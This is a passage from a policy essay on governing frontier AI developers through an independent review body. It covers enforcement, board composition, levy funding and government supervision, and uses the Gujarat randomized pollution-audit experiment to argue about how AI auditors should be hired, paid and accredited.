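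### Who opens a case, and who pays

An AI body could start by letting its staff alone decide which cases to pursue, as the SEC required of the NASD in 1996. Thomas would keep enforcement staff separate from the technical staff who design the tests. This would also keep the people who check compliance out of negotiations with developers over what to test. The board could decide a disputed case but not start one. A developer that contested a finding would first enter settlement talks. A formal decision could be appealed to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

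Investigators who work without members may misunderstand the technology. Thomas would borrow engineers from the companies, but only for the committees that draft the rules. Independent staff can also be lenient on their own, as at the New York Stock Exchange, where staff set the thresholds that let most violations through. Settlement talks could also let serious cases end quietly in promises to improve. No study has isolated the effect of the 1996 change, so the case for it rests mainly on how badly the old committees worked.

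An independent board could protect investigators from pressure. FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar margin of two or three seats. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates. Each candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could veto the choice.

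Thomas wants this double approval so that the industry respects the independent governors. But it would also let industry governors reject anyone who seemed likely to be tough on them, and after a few rounds of appointments the independent majority might no longer be independent in practice. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a related worry about FINRA, "composition drift", in which the public representatives' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. Giving the supervisor or the independent governors alone the final say would reduce this risk, but the board would lose some expertise and industry support.

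The best evidence for independent directors comes from corporate auditing. Auditors exposed a larger share of frauds after independent directors gained control over hiring them, but other things also changed and may explain some of the increase.

Even an independent board has to worry about losing its funding if a few members provide it. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that supply computing power, so that developers could not threaten to stop paying. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on computing. To use invented figures, if customers spent $200 billion a year and the limits were 0.1% and 0.3%, the body would receive between $200 million and $600 million a year.

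The levy would raise prices for customers who have nothing to do with frontier models. It would also work less well if the main suppliers of computing power were developers themselves, as Google is, because they could lobby over the rate. Because the supervisor would approve the budget, a hostile administration could keep it near the minimum. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and proposes that companies pay only for shared testing tools, so that no industry money funds the people who define "safe" and "tested". This would protect the standards better than a levy, but somebody else would have to pay for them.

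Changing who pays would also solve only part of the problem, since the SEC missed Madoff without any industry funding. A levy can remove a reason for leniency, but examiners could still fail to ask for an independent record.

### A supervisor with its own powers

Thomas would give the government supervisor the power to bring cases against developers directly. The review body would have a legal duty to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for neglecting that duty. He expects the body to handle examinations and lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model, while the supervisor concentrates on violations that call for a large fine or a model's suspension.

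DeMarzo and colleagues' model supports this arrangement, since an SRO in the model investigates more when the government might step in. Consistent with this, the NASD brought more cases over broken quotes once the SEC took an interest.

But the supervisor needs its own information, as the example with the separate enforcer shows. It could reexamine a random sample of developers and compare its results with the review body's. It also needs penalties it can realistically use. The SEC could not have done without the NASD, and an AI supervisor likewise could not shut down the only review body, so it would need lesser powers, such as ordering the body to reopen a case or removing the official who closed it.

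Direct supervision would duplicate some work, could delay releases, and would expose AI companies to political pressure. A president could use the supervisor against a company he disliked or tell it to ignore one he favored. Thomas's plan would limit the danger to disfavored companies by letting developers appeal to the courts, but courts are much less useful when an agency does nothing.

Publishing findings and reasons would let outsiders notice such inaction. The body could report how many signals it received, how many became inquiries and why staff closed the rest. These figures would have shown that New York Stock Exchange staff dropped most of their alerts about specialists. A written reason for each closed case would also have made it harder for the NASD to dismiss complaints under unpublished criteria.

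Secrecy is sometimes justified. A report on a model's weakness could help attackers before the developer fixed it, and an accusation could harm a company that turned out to have done nothing wrong. The body could delay publication for a fixed period and leave out technical details, as long as the supervisor saw the full file. Developers might still become less candid with examiners, and the published reasons could turn into stock phrases from which the public would learn very little.

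### The Gujarat experiment

Most of the evidence so far is historical, from periods when many things changed at once. But economists tested one safeguard in a randomized experiment that changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

The Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for highly polluting industrial plants in 1996. Each plant hired an auditor to visit three times a year, measure its air and water pollution and send the results to the state's pollution control board. An auditor who filed false reports could in principle be barred from auditing, but regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while testing a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

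*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the board in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
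| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat checks | No regular checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had technicians repeat readings at a sample of plants under the usual system. For soot and dust, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the technicians found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the technicians found only 19% in that range.

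Under the usual system, repeat checks found 56% of readings across all pollutants within the limits, while auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one. This suggests that the firms were responding to the rules, and not simply that the new system had attracted more honest auditors.

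Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research center behind the project, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

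This pattern makes sense given how the board punished plants. Honest audits changed behavior where a severe penalty was likely. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit.

A second part of the experiment increased inspections without changing what followed them. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an earlier report to one of the project's funders, gives preliminary results. Retired officials roughly doubled inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. The board cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

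The experiment cannot show which part of the new audit system mattered most, because the plants received all of it together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomized when they began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, repeat checks would have less effect because a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business. Random assignment would also achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of testing.

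The size of the effect on pollution is also uncertain. A few extremely dirty plants under the usual system strongly influenced the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They measured only two years, and the people doing the repeat checks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

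Gujarat's board approved changes to its audit rules in 2012, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulators can choose who audits whom. Plants pay a fixed amount for the audits.

### Who should hire and accredit AI auditors

Under the White House accord, each of the six companies is to choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants used to. An AI review body could adapt the system that Gujarat adopted later. It would assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from the levy and set the fee high enough to cover serious testing. A second team would repeat a random sample of the tests, and the auditors would not know in advance which ones. As a hypothetical example, if auditors ran fifty tests at each of six companies, repeating a fifth of them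 would mean sixty extra tests.

Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Two technicians who sample the same chimney in the same month should get similar readings, but two honest AI auditors may disagree because the field hasn't agreed on a test. Repeat checks would work best for narrow questions, such as whether the developer reported a test result accurately. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could also discourage auditors from trying new methods that might find something unexpected.

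Qualified people are also scarce. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, so random assignment was practical. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would be auditing. If an approved list had only three firms, companies could guess which one would audit them. An auditor would also need time to learn an unfamiliar developer's systems. For complex work of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Longer assignments would save time but give each auditor longer to grow close to the company.

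Random assignment will also probably improve AI auditing less than it improved pollution auditing. Gujarat's auditors had often not taken the readings at all, so there was much room for improvement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for independent auditors under credible oversight and is more flexible about payment. It says that when clients pay auditors directly, publishing the terms of an audit and following industry standards may improve quality. Auditors should also avoid earning so much from one client that people could reasonably doubt their independence, which would be easier for firms that also do other kinds of work. These rules are more practical than random assignment while experts are so few, but they let the company choose a more agreeable auditor next time.

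Some auditors want stricter rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so an auditor could review controls it had helped to design. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside checks on auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from such rules, but the accord does leave these matters undefined.

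Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful rivals. Evidence from Gujarat supports this, since the going price of an audit there was too low to pay for proper measurements. Desai acknowledges that strict requirements could also make audits too expensive for smaller developers.

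Accreditation means little without a standard to audit against. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) proposes copying the board that writes international accounting standards. Accountants' professional bodies founded the board in 1973 and ran it for years. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began taking salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. Gadinis prefers this design to a federal agency because the agency's head would answer to the president.

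An independent board of this kind could stop AI companies from writing the criteria for their own audits, but it would not change who hires the auditor. Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, so an auditor who exposes a client risks losing its business. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would reportedly certify auditors, which could make the problem worse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would set up the body that decides who is qualified to audit them. An auditor that upset one of these companies might risk losing its certification as well as its contract. California began registering AI inspectors in September 2026, according to Gadinis. Public registration of this kind would at least put the decision about who is qualified outside the companies'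 control.
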